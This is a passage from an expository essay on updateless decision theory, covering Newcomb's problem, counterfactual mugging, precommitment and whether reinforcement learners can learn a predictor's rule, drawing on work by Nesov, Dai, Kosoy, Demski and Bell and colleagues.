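# Updateless Decisions, Precommitment and Learning About a Predictor

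## Predictors, policies and commitments

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories about how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world. According to UDT, an agent should follow the plan that was best by the probabilities it held before it saw the evidence, even if the evidence makes another action look better.

Suppose an agent resolved years ago to hand over $100 whenever it was asked to by a being that predicts people's behavior and gives large sums to those it expects to pay. The agent knew little about such beings at the time. Now it meets one and learns how this one behaves, including whom it rewards and for what. The old resolution may suit this being's behavior or conflict with it. The agent can keep the resolution on the grounds that it was the best plan given what the agent knew then, or it can decide again using what it knows now.

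A predictor is a being or process whose treatment of the agent depends on a forecast of what the agent does or would do. Writers often call it Omega. The predictor's rule maps each forecast to an action, such as "fill the box if the agent is forecast to take only one". In the best-known examples, the agent knows this rule for certain when it chooses.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first of these examples, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. As far as they know, the being has never been wrong about them. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, describe a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take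 only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor, Omega, puts the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicts one-boxing. By the time the agent chooses, Omega has either filled the box or left it empty, and has gone away.

Two theories of choice give opposite answers. On causal decision theory, an agent should do what best promotes good outcomes, whatever its act may indicate about things it cannot affect. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

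U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), summed over K,

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter: the box is full, or it is empty. Let q be the agent's probability that it is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every q, so the causal theorist takes both boxes.

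Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability given the act. Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* describes it as the most prominent rival to the causal theory. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that one-boxes should expect $990,000 on average, and an agent that two-boxes $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

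A variant of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both boxes here, since doing so guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly all those who irrationally take one box end up with a million, while most of those who rationally take both leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theorists, who take one box in the original problem, also take both here, because once an agent has conditioned on seeing the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there.

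### Counterfactual mugging

The problem at the centre of the debate about updatelessness goes a step further, because in it the agent gains nothing at all in the situation where it has to act. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, tells it as follows. Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, appears and reports that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and for that reason Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Nesov adds that the deal is unique and that Omega will never return. (With repeated muggings the agent would have future prizes to think of, which makes the choice easier.)

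Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Causal and evidential theorists both refuse at that point: handing over the money neither causes a prize nor indicates one. The refusal does assume that the agent is sure of being the real one. If Omega forecasts by running a simulation, and the agent thinks it might itself be the simulated copy, then paying could cause or indicate a real gain, and, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, both theories can end up recommending payment. (LessWrong is an internet forum on which much of this theory first appeared.) The puzzle concerns an agent without that doubt.

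The case for refusing is that the $4,950 is an average over two branches, and the agent knows that one of them is not actual. Several commenters under Nesov's post asked in reply what kind of agent one would want to be. If Omega tells someone "the coin fell heads, but I predicted you would have refused," that person will wish they had been a payer, and a person can only be a payer by paying when asked. This explains why the disposition is valuable, but it does not explain why an agent already facing tails should care, since the person with that regret exists only in the heads branch.

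### Policies, priors and updating

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The prior is the set of probabilities used to judge a policy before taking the evidence in question into account. To update is to replace the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. An updateful agent chooses each action using probabilities conditional on everything it has observed so far. An updateless agent finds the policy that is best according to the prior and follows it whatever it observes.

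As a formula, the updateless agent selects

π\* = the policy π that maximises Σ P(w | π) U(w), summed over w.

Here w is a way the world might go, U(w) is its utility to the agent, and P(w | π) is its prior probability given that the agent follows π. On observing o, the updateless agent takes π\*(o), the action its policy assigns to o. An updateful evidential agent would instead take the action a that maximises Σ P(w | o, a) U(w). The observation changes the probabilities the updateful agent uses, but only determines which action from the policy the updateless agent carries out. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives a version of the updateless rule in which the agent is an algorithm and a policy is a mapping from its inputs to its outputs. McAllister points out that an algorithm that stores its best mapping never has to calculate an expected utility again.

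An updateless agent still uses what it observes. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its forecasts are scored with a logarithmic formula. The policy with the best average score, over all the orders in which the balls might come out, is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent therefore says 5/10 at first, and 4/9 after one red ball. An ordinary Bayesian who updates after every draw states the same numbers. The two procedures agree in most problems, but they differ when what happens in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as with Omega's coin.

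The formula ranges over whole policies because Dai later found that his first version, which chose each action separately by its prior expected utility, can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, an experimenter shows the agent the result of a coin toss and lets it choose $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen on the other result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that picks one action at a time may take $10 because it expects its simulated counterpart to take $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses $20 on either result, since that policy pays more than any other.

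Dai models counterfactual mugging as a small computer program with two possible runs, one for each result of the coin, and swaps the roles of heads and tails. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. The agent still counts both runs after it learns how the coin fell. Dai adds the condition that the agent must believe its choosing to pay makes a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely. With these stakes, paying is the better policy if it raises the probability of that forecast by more than one percentage point.

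Policies can matter even when the predictor is an ordinary person. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat leaves Alice worse off than letting the matter go, so if she considers only her options at that point, she lets it go. Bob can foresee this, so he steals. If Alice's policy is to retaliate, she loses less often, provided that Bob rarely steals from people with such a policy. Standard game theory excludes this policy because it requires every part of a plan to be worth carrying out when the time comes, a requirement that updateless theorists drop.

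Accounts differ on who invented updateless decision theory. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, and Dai posted his procedure on 13 August, without yet using the name "updateless". LessWrong credits Dai alone. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names Dai and Nesov as co-inventors, which fits the record better because Nesov's post already contains the evaluation from before the coin toss, which Dai turned into a general procedure. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that Joshua Von Korff had come up with much the same puzzle.

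### Binding acts, resolutions and updateless policies

People often describe an updateless agent as having "precommitted" to paying. A precommitment is an act that fixes a later action, whether or not the agent would still choose that action when the time comes. Discussions of Omega tend to use the word for things that work quite differently.

A binding act changes the situation the agent later faces. In Nesov's example, the agent signs a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and the agent does not pay. When the coin falls tails, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so even a thoroughly updateful agent pays. The agent needs no unusual reasoning at the moment of payment, but it must have known enough about the deal beforehand to write the contract.

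A resolution without enforcement does not change the payoffs. An agent that resolved to pay can still keep its $100 without penalty when the time comes, and by updateful reasoning it should. The resolution therefore affects its choice only if the agent gives weight to having made it, or if making it changed the agent's character. Omega predicts what the agent would do, so the agent gains nothing from a vow it would break. One commenter on Nesov's post doubted that people can tell which of their vows they would keep, because people respond differently to a distant prospect than to a situation in front of them. A resolution is a precommitment in the sense defined above only if it fixes the later action.

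An updateless policy requires no earlier act, so the agent may never have heard of Omega before today. When Omega asks, the agent works out which policy is best according to its prior and follows it. LessWrong describes a UDT agent as behaving as if it had made all the commitments it would have liked to make, without having to think of each beforehand. The theory can apply to Nesov's story only because it requires no earlier act. Nesov stresses that explicit precommitment is not an option there, because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

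Not everyone accepts that an agent should pay because it would have committed to paying. One commenter under Nesov's post objected that Omega's game rewards a precommitment, but Omega is now asking for a commitment, and the two require different calculations because the agent has learned something in between. An agent with a signed contract can answer that it would face a penalty for not paying. The updateless agent faces no such penalty, so it must defend acting on the earlier calculation. Philosophers who write about binding mostly ask whether an updateful agent would bind itself in advance. Even if it would, that does not settle what an agent that has not bound itself should do.

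### Three vantage points

Saying that an agent should act on the earlier calculation presupposes that it is clear which earlier calculation is meant. A vantage point is the state of knowledge from which one evaluates a policy or a commitment. Counterfactual mugging has three vantage points that matter, and the value of being an agent who pays differs between them.

| Vantage point | What the agent knows | Value of paying, compared with refusing |
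|---|---|---|
| Early | Neither the predictor's rule nor the result of the coin | Depends on how probable the agent finds this predictor and others with different rules |
| Middle | The rule, but not the result | +$4,950 |
| Late | The rule, and that the coin fell tails | −$100 |

These are states of knowledge and need not match the order of events. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so heads was never going to happen. A comment under his post suggests that Omega could even announce that it will toss the coin a thousand years from now and already foresees tails. The expected value of $4,950 is the same in both cases, because it requires only that the agent give heads and tails equal probability.

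People usually argue for paying from the middle vantage point. Nesov asks the reader to consider the situation before the toss, and his description of it already includes Omega, its honesty, the $100 and the $10,000. Yet in his story the agent learns of the game and the result together, so it goes straight from the early vantage point to the late one and never knows the rule while still unsure about the coin. The expected gain of $4,950 is therefore calculated from a constructed state of knowledge, which includes the rule Omega disclosed but leaves out that the coin landed tails.

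*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, questions the same point by asking where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. Someone who hears the problem as a puzzle knows the rule but has seen no coin land, so they can assign 0.5 to each outcome. If they can decide now what they would do, they have good reason to choose paying. The agent in the story has no chance to reflect before learning how the coin landed.

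Attempts to state a general principle quickly run into the gap. Under Nesov's post, a commenter called MBlume proposed taking any action to which one's past self would have precommitted "given perfect knowledge" and one's current preferences. He soon saw that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and so would have committed to nothing. He then tried the weaker condition that the past self could have learned some true fact that would have led it to commit. Omega's rule is such a fact, but the result of the toss is also true, and a past self that learned both would have refused. Another commenter asked which information set to use when evaluating the choice, and observed that the late one seemed the most natural.

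Another critic in the same discussion posed a dilemma. Either the agent judges policies by a prior from before it knew which predictors it would face, and never revises that judgement, or it judges them knowing that it faces Omega and that the coin fell tails. The critic thought the first option plainly wrong, and under the second, paying only loses money. These options leave out the middle vantage point, where the agent updates on the rule but not on the coin. Anyone who wants to add it must explain why the agent should update on one and not the other.

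UDT's formula doesn't supply that account, because it takes the prior as given. Dai intends his procedure to run over every program that the agent's universe might be, and he even suggests all mathematical structures as the default. A prior that broad belongs to the early vantage point. But his worked example of counterfactual mugging contains a single program, with Omega's rule written into it and the coin left open, so he computes it from the middle vantage point. A commenter in the discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* acknowledges this difference, noting that thought experiments normally specify the agent's prior over worlds, whereas a real agent would use some broad prior and would pay only because muggers are more likely to exist than "anti-muggers".

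An anti-mugger, which the commenters called No-mega, is a predictor with the opposite rule. It gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let q be the agent's early probability of meeting Omega and r its early probability of meeting No-mega. At that early point, a policy of paying is worth $4,950q − $10,000r more than a policy of refusing. If the two predictors seem equally likely, refusing is the better policy. Once the agent learns, before the coin lands, that it faces Omega and that there is no No-mega, the difference becomes $4,950 and paying is better.

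The agent with the old resolution decided to pay when it could only guess at q and r, and it has since learned the rule of the predictor it faces. If it may recompute its policy with that knowledge, it needs a reason not to take account of the coin as well. If it may not recompute, it is left with a policy based on its early guesses, however badly they fit this predictor.

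## Learning a predictor's rule by meeting it repeatedly

An agent can take account of a predictor's rule only if it can learn the rule. Writers on Newcomb's problem usually stipulate that the agent already knows it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that asks what would be different if its decision procedure had a different output. To answer, the agent needs a graph of everything that varies with that output, including other people's forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has this graph, and say that deriving it from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

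Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks this gap undermines the usual approach. In comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that decision theorists wrongly separate learning a model of the world from choosing an action given that model. They assume a convenient form of model, such as a causal network, and then argue about how to choose with it. In her view, a type of model is meaningful only together with a procedure for learning models of that type. For example, an agent that believes Omega fills the box for one-boxers must have acquired that belief somehow.

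Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that people can use a model that separates the two problems without believing that they are separate. Someone who uses calculus to find the volume of a sphere doesn't have to believe that space is infinitely divisible. This is a fair defence of stipulating the rule, provided the stipulation is close to what a learner would end up believing. For Newcomb's problem, one can work out what a learner would end up doing, and the answer depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts.

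### One-boxing because it pays

Learning normally takes a series of events, so Kosoy has the agent play Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Her agent is a reinforcement learner, a program that tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more. A "value-based" learner keeps an estimate of what each action earns and corrects it after each try. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores, meaning it tries another action to see what happens.

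Suppose Omega's forecast always matches what the agent does in that round. The agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it takes one box and only $1,000 whenever it takes both, because the opaque box is then empty. After a few tries of each, it estimates that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so from then on it takes one box except when exploring. Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem, because one-boxing gets it the money.

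The result is surprising because a reinforcement learner looks like a causal decision theorist. It treats its actions as inputs it can set freely and learns what follows from them. Kosoy's explanation is that the causal relations in the learned model are not physical. The agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. An observer who saw Omega fill the box in advance would call that belief false, but the agent sees only its actions and winnings, which would look the same if the belief were true.

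Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, makes the point more generally. The law of effect is psychologists' name for the tendency to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards. An agent that follows this tendency in a series of Newcomb-like problems acts as evidential decision theory recommends. It never has to decide whether its choice caused the reward or was only correlated with it.

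### When the predictor reads a probability

The calculation changes if the agent can choose at random and Omega predicts only the probability of each action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their policies assign a probability to each action, and they define a Newcomblike decision process as an environment whose rewards and later states can depend on the policy as well as on the action taken.

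Let x be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that Omega fills the opaque box with probability x. The box is equally likely to be full whether the agent takes one box or both, so the agent averages $1,000,000x in rounds where it takes one box and $1,000,000x + $1,000 in rounds where it takes both. Over all rounds, it averages $1,000 + $999,000x.

| Probability of one-boxing (x) | Average in one-box rounds | Average in two-box rounds | Average over all rounds |
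|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 if it ever tried | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 if it ever tried | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In every row two-boxing looks $1,000 better, so a learner that compares the two actions has a reason to lower x. As x falls, the learner's earnings fall too. At x = 0 it takes both boxes every time and gets $1,000, and if it tries taking one box, it gets nothing. Through experience, the learner has arrived at the causal theorist's calculation, with x in place of the agent's probability that the box is full.

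Bell and colleagues generalize this using a concept from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability is one of the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing with certainty is strongly ratifiable, because taking both boxes is the better action when Omega expects it. One-boxing with certainty is not, because the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes when Omega expects one-boxing. Nor is any policy that randomizes between the two, so two-boxing with certainty is the only strongly ratifiable policy, even though it earns the least.

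Bell and colleagues' main theorem is that if a learner meets two conditions, any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states it visits infinitely often. The learner must become greedy in the limit, meaning that the estimated value of its actions approaches the highest available. Its estimates must also become accurate if its policy converges. The theorem holds because if the limiting policy took an action that was worse than another, given that policy, accurate estimates would eventually show the difference and the learner would move away from that policy. So a value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot converge to one-boxing against a predictor that knows its action probabilities.

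A learner that stops trying two-boxing never finds out about the extra $1,000. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only that the limiting policy is weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions it takes are equally good given the policy. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition trivially. A learner that settles on one-boxing early and stops experimenting can therefore keep one-boxing, and will be richer than one that keeps testing its options.

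A learner can also earn well without ever converging. Suppose it favours whichever action has the higher average so far, experiments so rarely that the forecast barely changes, and starts out one-boxing at $1,000,000 a round. When it first tries both boxes, it gets $1,001,000. Two-boxing now has the higher average, so the learner switches. Omega reads the new policy and leaves the box empty, so the learner gets $1,000 and its average for two-boxing drops to $501,000. It goes back to one-boxing, and it will need about a thousand more experiments before two-boxing looks better again. Its policy keeps switching forever, as the theorem allows, yet it takes one box in nearly every round. A learner of the same type that starts out two-boxing keeps two-boxing, because its experiments with one box earn nothing.

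A separate theorem by Bell and colleagues, about long-run frequencies, is consistent with this. If a learner of this type takes several actions with positive frequency in the long run, those actions must all earn the same amount when taken with certainty. One-boxing with certainty earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing with certainty earns $1,000. So if the frequencies settle, the learner must take one of the two actions in practically all rounds, but the theorem does not determine which one.

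### Learners that never settle

Two-boxing is a stable outcome, but in other games a value-based learner may find no stable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment is continuous, meaning that its response changes gradually as the policy changes. They expect environments to be continuous in practice, because a predictor that estimates the agent's odds by sampling its behaviour will respond gradually. Even when such a policy exists, a learner won't necessarily reach it.

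In Death in Damascus, a standard example from the 1970s, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. If Death can predict only the probability of each choice, choosing each city half the time is the best policy and also the only strongly ratifiable one. A learner that takes the action it currently values most, apart from rare experiments, cannot mix evenly, so it cannot converge. A "softmax" learner mixes more smoothly. It chooses higher-valued actions more often, and a parameter called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Bell and colleagues construct a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which even this learner almost surely fails to converge if its temperature falls slowly.

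Their experiments give a more mixed picture. One changed the payoffs in Death in Damascus so that the agent gets 0 if it meets Death in Damascus, 5 if it meets him in Aleppo, and 10 if it escapes him in either city. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and this is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. The softmax learner, run 20,000 times at each of many cooling speeds, reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough. In a second experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose its moves with the same probabilities, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Five runs showed no sign of settling, and the paper conjectures that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game. Learners that chose whichever move they currently rated highest switched between rock, paper and scissors in ever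 longer cycles.

These experiments bear on Newcomb's problem only indirectly. They show that ordinary learning can do well when the best policy is ratifiable, but can fail even in a small game. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is not strongly ratifiable, so slower cooling can't make the learner settle on it.

### Where the two accounts differ

Kosoy's claim about "any" reinforcement learner and the theorem assume different predictors, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. She notes that a perfect predictor requires either an agent that doesn't randomise or access to the agent's random bits. In both cases the forecast matches the action. She mentions the predictor that responds to a probability as a harder variant, because the agent can't easily discover such behaviour from experience. Bell and colleagues grant that Omega forecasts the action itself in most versions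 of Newcomb's problem, and say that one can model that version as an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend only on the state and the action.

They agree about the mathematics, though "any reinforcement learning algorithm" is too strong unless one adds that the forecast tracks the action. They differ over which predictor is worth studying. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI systems. A program can choose pseudo-randomly, so that nobody foresees the particular choice, but anyone with its source code may know the odds.

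The evidential theory doesn't solve the learner's problem in this version. Once x has settled at, say, 0.9, today's action is no evidence about today's forecast, because Omega filled the box with probability 0.9 however the agent's random choice came out. An evidential reasoner who knows x and compares single actions therefore also prefers both boxes. To see what one-boxing is worth, the agent has to compare policies. It could play 1,000 rounds at x = 0.9 and another 1,000 at x = 0.1. Within each block, two-boxing earns about $1,000 a round more than one-boxing, but the first block averages about $900,100 a round and the second about $100,900. An agent that keeps records for each policy can thus learn the rule from its winnings. Bell and colleagues mention learners that estimate the value of a whole policy, which would in principle avoid the problem, but they leave open how practical such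 learners are.

A more recent program does compare policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing and responds to it with some degree of accuracy. One-boxing is the best policy when the accuracy is above 0.55, two-boxing is best below that, and the agent picked the best policy at every level tested. However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its beliefs didn't change with what it observed. The experiment therefore shows that comparing policies gives the right answer once the agent knows the predictor's rule, but doesn't test whether the agent could have found that rule.

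### XOR blackmail

A learner that repeats what paid will one-box when the forecast matches its action, but the same habit costs it money in a problem called XOR blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she would pay, or the house has termites and she would refuse. XOR is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

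Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, she can be sure that her house has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure that it does. An evidential theorist therefore pays. But paying does not affect the termites. It only determines whether she is someone who gets such letters when her house is sound or someone who gets them when it is infested. Under both causal decision theory and the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, she should refuse.

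Kosoy repeats the problem so that an agent could learn it. In each round, the agent may get a letter, and if it does, it pays or refuses. At the end of the round, it sees whether it has termites. Let p be the probability of an infestation in a round and c its cost. With p = 0.01 and c = $1,000,000, termites cost the agent pc = $10,000 a round on average, whatever it does about letters. An agent that always refuses loses nothing more. An agent that always pays gets a letter in every round without termites, which is 99% of rounds, and pays $1,000 each time, so it loses $10,990 a round on average.

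A learner that records only what happened after each letter will wrongly learn to pay, because it lost $1,000 each time it paid and $1,000,000 each time it refused. Letters then arrive in almost every round. Kosoy argues that ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees little here because the environment, which contains Omega, is more complex than the agent, so the agent cannot hold a full model of it.

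Her remedy is to let the agent learn incomplete models. An incomplete model makes predictions about some of what happens and none about the rest. The agent credits each such model only with the payoff that it could secure if the model were true, however badly things went in the part about which the model predicts nothing. Two of these models matter here:

- Φ1: an infestation happens with probability p, whether or not a letter arrives and whether or not the agent pays.
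- Φ2: if the agent pays, there is no infestation.

Neither model predicts when letters arrive. If Φ1 is true, the agent can guarantee an average payoff of −pc, here −$10,000 a round, by refusing every letter. If Φ2 is true, paying protects the house, but the agent can pay only when a letter comes. In the worst case, termites infest the house without a letter arriving, so Φ2 guarantees only −c, or −$1,000,000. If a true model is among those Kosoy's agent started with and could learn, the agent's payoff converges to at least what that model guarantees. It must then end up losing no more than $10,000 a round, which it can do only by refusing.

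Φ2 is false as a claim about what paying physically causes, but it is consistent with every round the agent will ever see. The agent disregards Φ2 because it guarantees so little, without having to find out that it is false. The method thus gives the causal theorist's answer even though the agent never settles what causes what.

Rival models that predict more about the letters do worse when the agent tests them. An agent that has always refused has seen letters in only one round in a hundred, each time with termites. It might suppose that letters will stay that rare and that paying will prevent the damage, which would reduce its losses to $10 a round. When it starts paying, letters arrive in 99 rounds out of 100, and the termites come in the rounds without a letter. This contradicts the agent's model, and a model that fits the new record predicts a loss of $10,990 a round. The agent may make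 a few payments before it rejects such models.

Incomplete models developed into infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can consider several possibilities without giving them probabilities, and judges each option by the worst of those possibilities. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that this theory basically solves Newcomb's problem and its relatives. A later post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, treats repeated versions of several such problems, including XOR blackmail. It states a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for such an agent to approximate the best decision, which is a more careful claim than the one in the interview. In 2019 Kosoy had made an exception for counterfactual mugging, which she thought incomplete models could handle only if the agent could precommit.

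Judging by the worst case helps an agent when its initial guesses are bad, but makes it do worse when they are good. Aryal and colleagues tested this on a gambling machine with two arms. In "risky" worlds, the arm that usually paid better sometimes lost the player 1,000. They measured regret, the shortfall from what a player with full knowledge would expect to earn. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent had assumed 1 per cent, its median regret was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 per cent were risky, as the Bayesian agent had assumed, its regret was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6.

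### A predictor weaker than the agent

So far, Omega has correctly forecast at least the agent's odds of making each choice. Abram Demski, another researcher in the discussion under Finnveden's post, agreed with Kosoy that learning and choosing belong together, but asked what her agent would do against a predictor that thinks much more slowly than it does. He worried that the agent might never settle, because whether it was taking one box or both, a model on which the other choice would earn more might look attractive.

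Kosoy answered that this depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model it completely and will see that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor examines only the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will end up taking both boxes. She doubted that every weak predictor is a reasonable test. One could write a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, with a code comment saying that it defects only because it knows the agent will. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about.

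He then changed the example so that the predictor learns from past choices, but the meetings are far apart and the agent discounts the future steeply. As a simple case, suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent took one box at their last meeting. Taking one box now costs the agent $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 at the next meeting. If a dollar at the next meeting is worth δ dollars now, one-boxing is worth it when δ is above 0.001. For an agent that discounts by 5 per cent a year, δ falls below 0.001 only if the meetings are more than about 140 years apart. If the prize in the opaque box is $2,000 instead, two-boxing is better when δ is below one half.

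Kosoy held that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers a present gain to a larger one later. Demski objected that the agent wants both boxes at each meeting, yet wishes it had been a predictable one-boxer and would gladly commit itself to one-boxing next time. He saw this as a flaw separate from the agent's preferences and compared it to hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing future rewards that leads people to make plans and then predictably want to break them. Kosoy agreed that the agent would make any such commitment the predictor could see, since it could then have both boxes now and a full box next time. But she replied that without a commitment, an agent that one-boxed in any round would get less utility by its own standards.

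She is right about the predictor in the example. The contents of the first box don't depend on anything the agent does, and when δ is below 0.001, each act of one-boxing costs more than it brings in, so no policy does better than taking both boxes every time. An agent that regrets this regrets its circumstances or its discount rate. Demski conceded this point for predictors whose first guess is random or fixed.

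His objection is stronger if the predictor is good from the start. He imagined that the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and think for a while before they first meet. The predictor might be a logical inductor, an algorithm that learns to estimate the answers to computations it doesn't have time to run. Such a predictor could forecast the agent's first choice from similar cases without having seen it play. A predictable one-boxer would then find $1,000,000 at the first meeting. The agent would prefer $1,000,000 now to $1,000 now however little it cares about later meetings, so impatience can't be its reason for two-boxing.

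Kosoy raised two difficulties. The first is that a much faster agent could work out a slow predictor's forecast and do the opposite, so one can't simply assume that the predictor gets it right. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no motive to, since it benefits from being predictable. The second is that the agent would have to learn somehow that the predictor is right on first meetings. It might learn this by meeting many predictors in turn, but then it would learn from experience that one-boxing makes them fill the box, and it would one-box. Demski's answer was to let the agent practise on smaller problems of the same kind during its thinking time. It could then discover that deciding early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning, earns more than thinking for longer.

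Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched how her own kind of agent could learn it. In her sketch, the predictor simulates the agent at the start of each round and succeeds unless the agent runs a computation too demanding for the predictor to copy. When the predictor fails, it leaves the box empty. The agent can then learn the incomplete model that if it avoids such computations and takes one box, the box will be full. Because this model guarantees a full box, the agent learns to one-box and avoid those computations. By this point the two largely agreed about what a learner could do. Two-boxing is a preference for the present if the forecast depends only on earlier choices, but it is a failure if the forecast depends on how the agent decides this time and the agent has had the chance to learn that.

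### The last meeting

Demski had another argument that doesn't need steep discounting. If an agent takes one box only for the sake of later rounds, it will take both when it knows this is the last such problem it will face. A predictor can easily foresee this and leaves the box empty.

When the agent knows which meeting is the last, the loss there can spread back to all the earlier ones. Game theorists know this pattern from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same, with taking one box in the place of cooperation. Drawing on this, Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, concluded that one should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if it comes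 only once. With a known last meeting, the agent acts as it would if the problem came only once. Suppose there are ten meetings. The agent will take both boxes at the tenth, and the predictor knows it, so taking one box at the ninth can't improve the tenth forecast. The agent therefore takes both at the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. It ends with $10,000, whereas a predictable one-boxer ends with $10 million.

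This unravelling requires a predictor that looks ahead. A predictor that copies the agent's previous choice will fill the tenth box if the agent took one box at the ninth meeting, whatever the agent plans to do next. Against such a predictor, the agent does best to take one box at each of the first nine meetings and both boxes at the tenth, and knowing which meeting is the last does not reduce its winnings.

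Kosoy replied that she is interested in agents that start out ignorant. They must care about a long future to have time to learn, and she judges them by how well they do as they discount the future less and less. That makes a single bad round at the end unimportant, but it doesn't answer Demski when the unravelling reaches back over many rounds. Her earlier point about repeated Newcomb is a better answer. An agent that has met a forward-looking predictor many times has seen a full box whenever it took one and an empty box whenever it took both. If it learns only from that record, it expects the same at the last meeting, so it takes one box and finds the money. It would take both only if it believed that today's choice makes no difference to today's box, and its record gives it no reason to believe that.

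## Rules that depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere

In the repeated Newcomb's problem, the agent makes its choice and learns what the box held in the same round. In counterfactual mugging, the choice and the prize never occur in the same round, because Omega asks for money only on tails and gives the prize only on heads, to agents that would have paid on tails. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy wrote that it is unclear how any agent could learn such a rule from observation.

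### The argument that the rule is unlearnable

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

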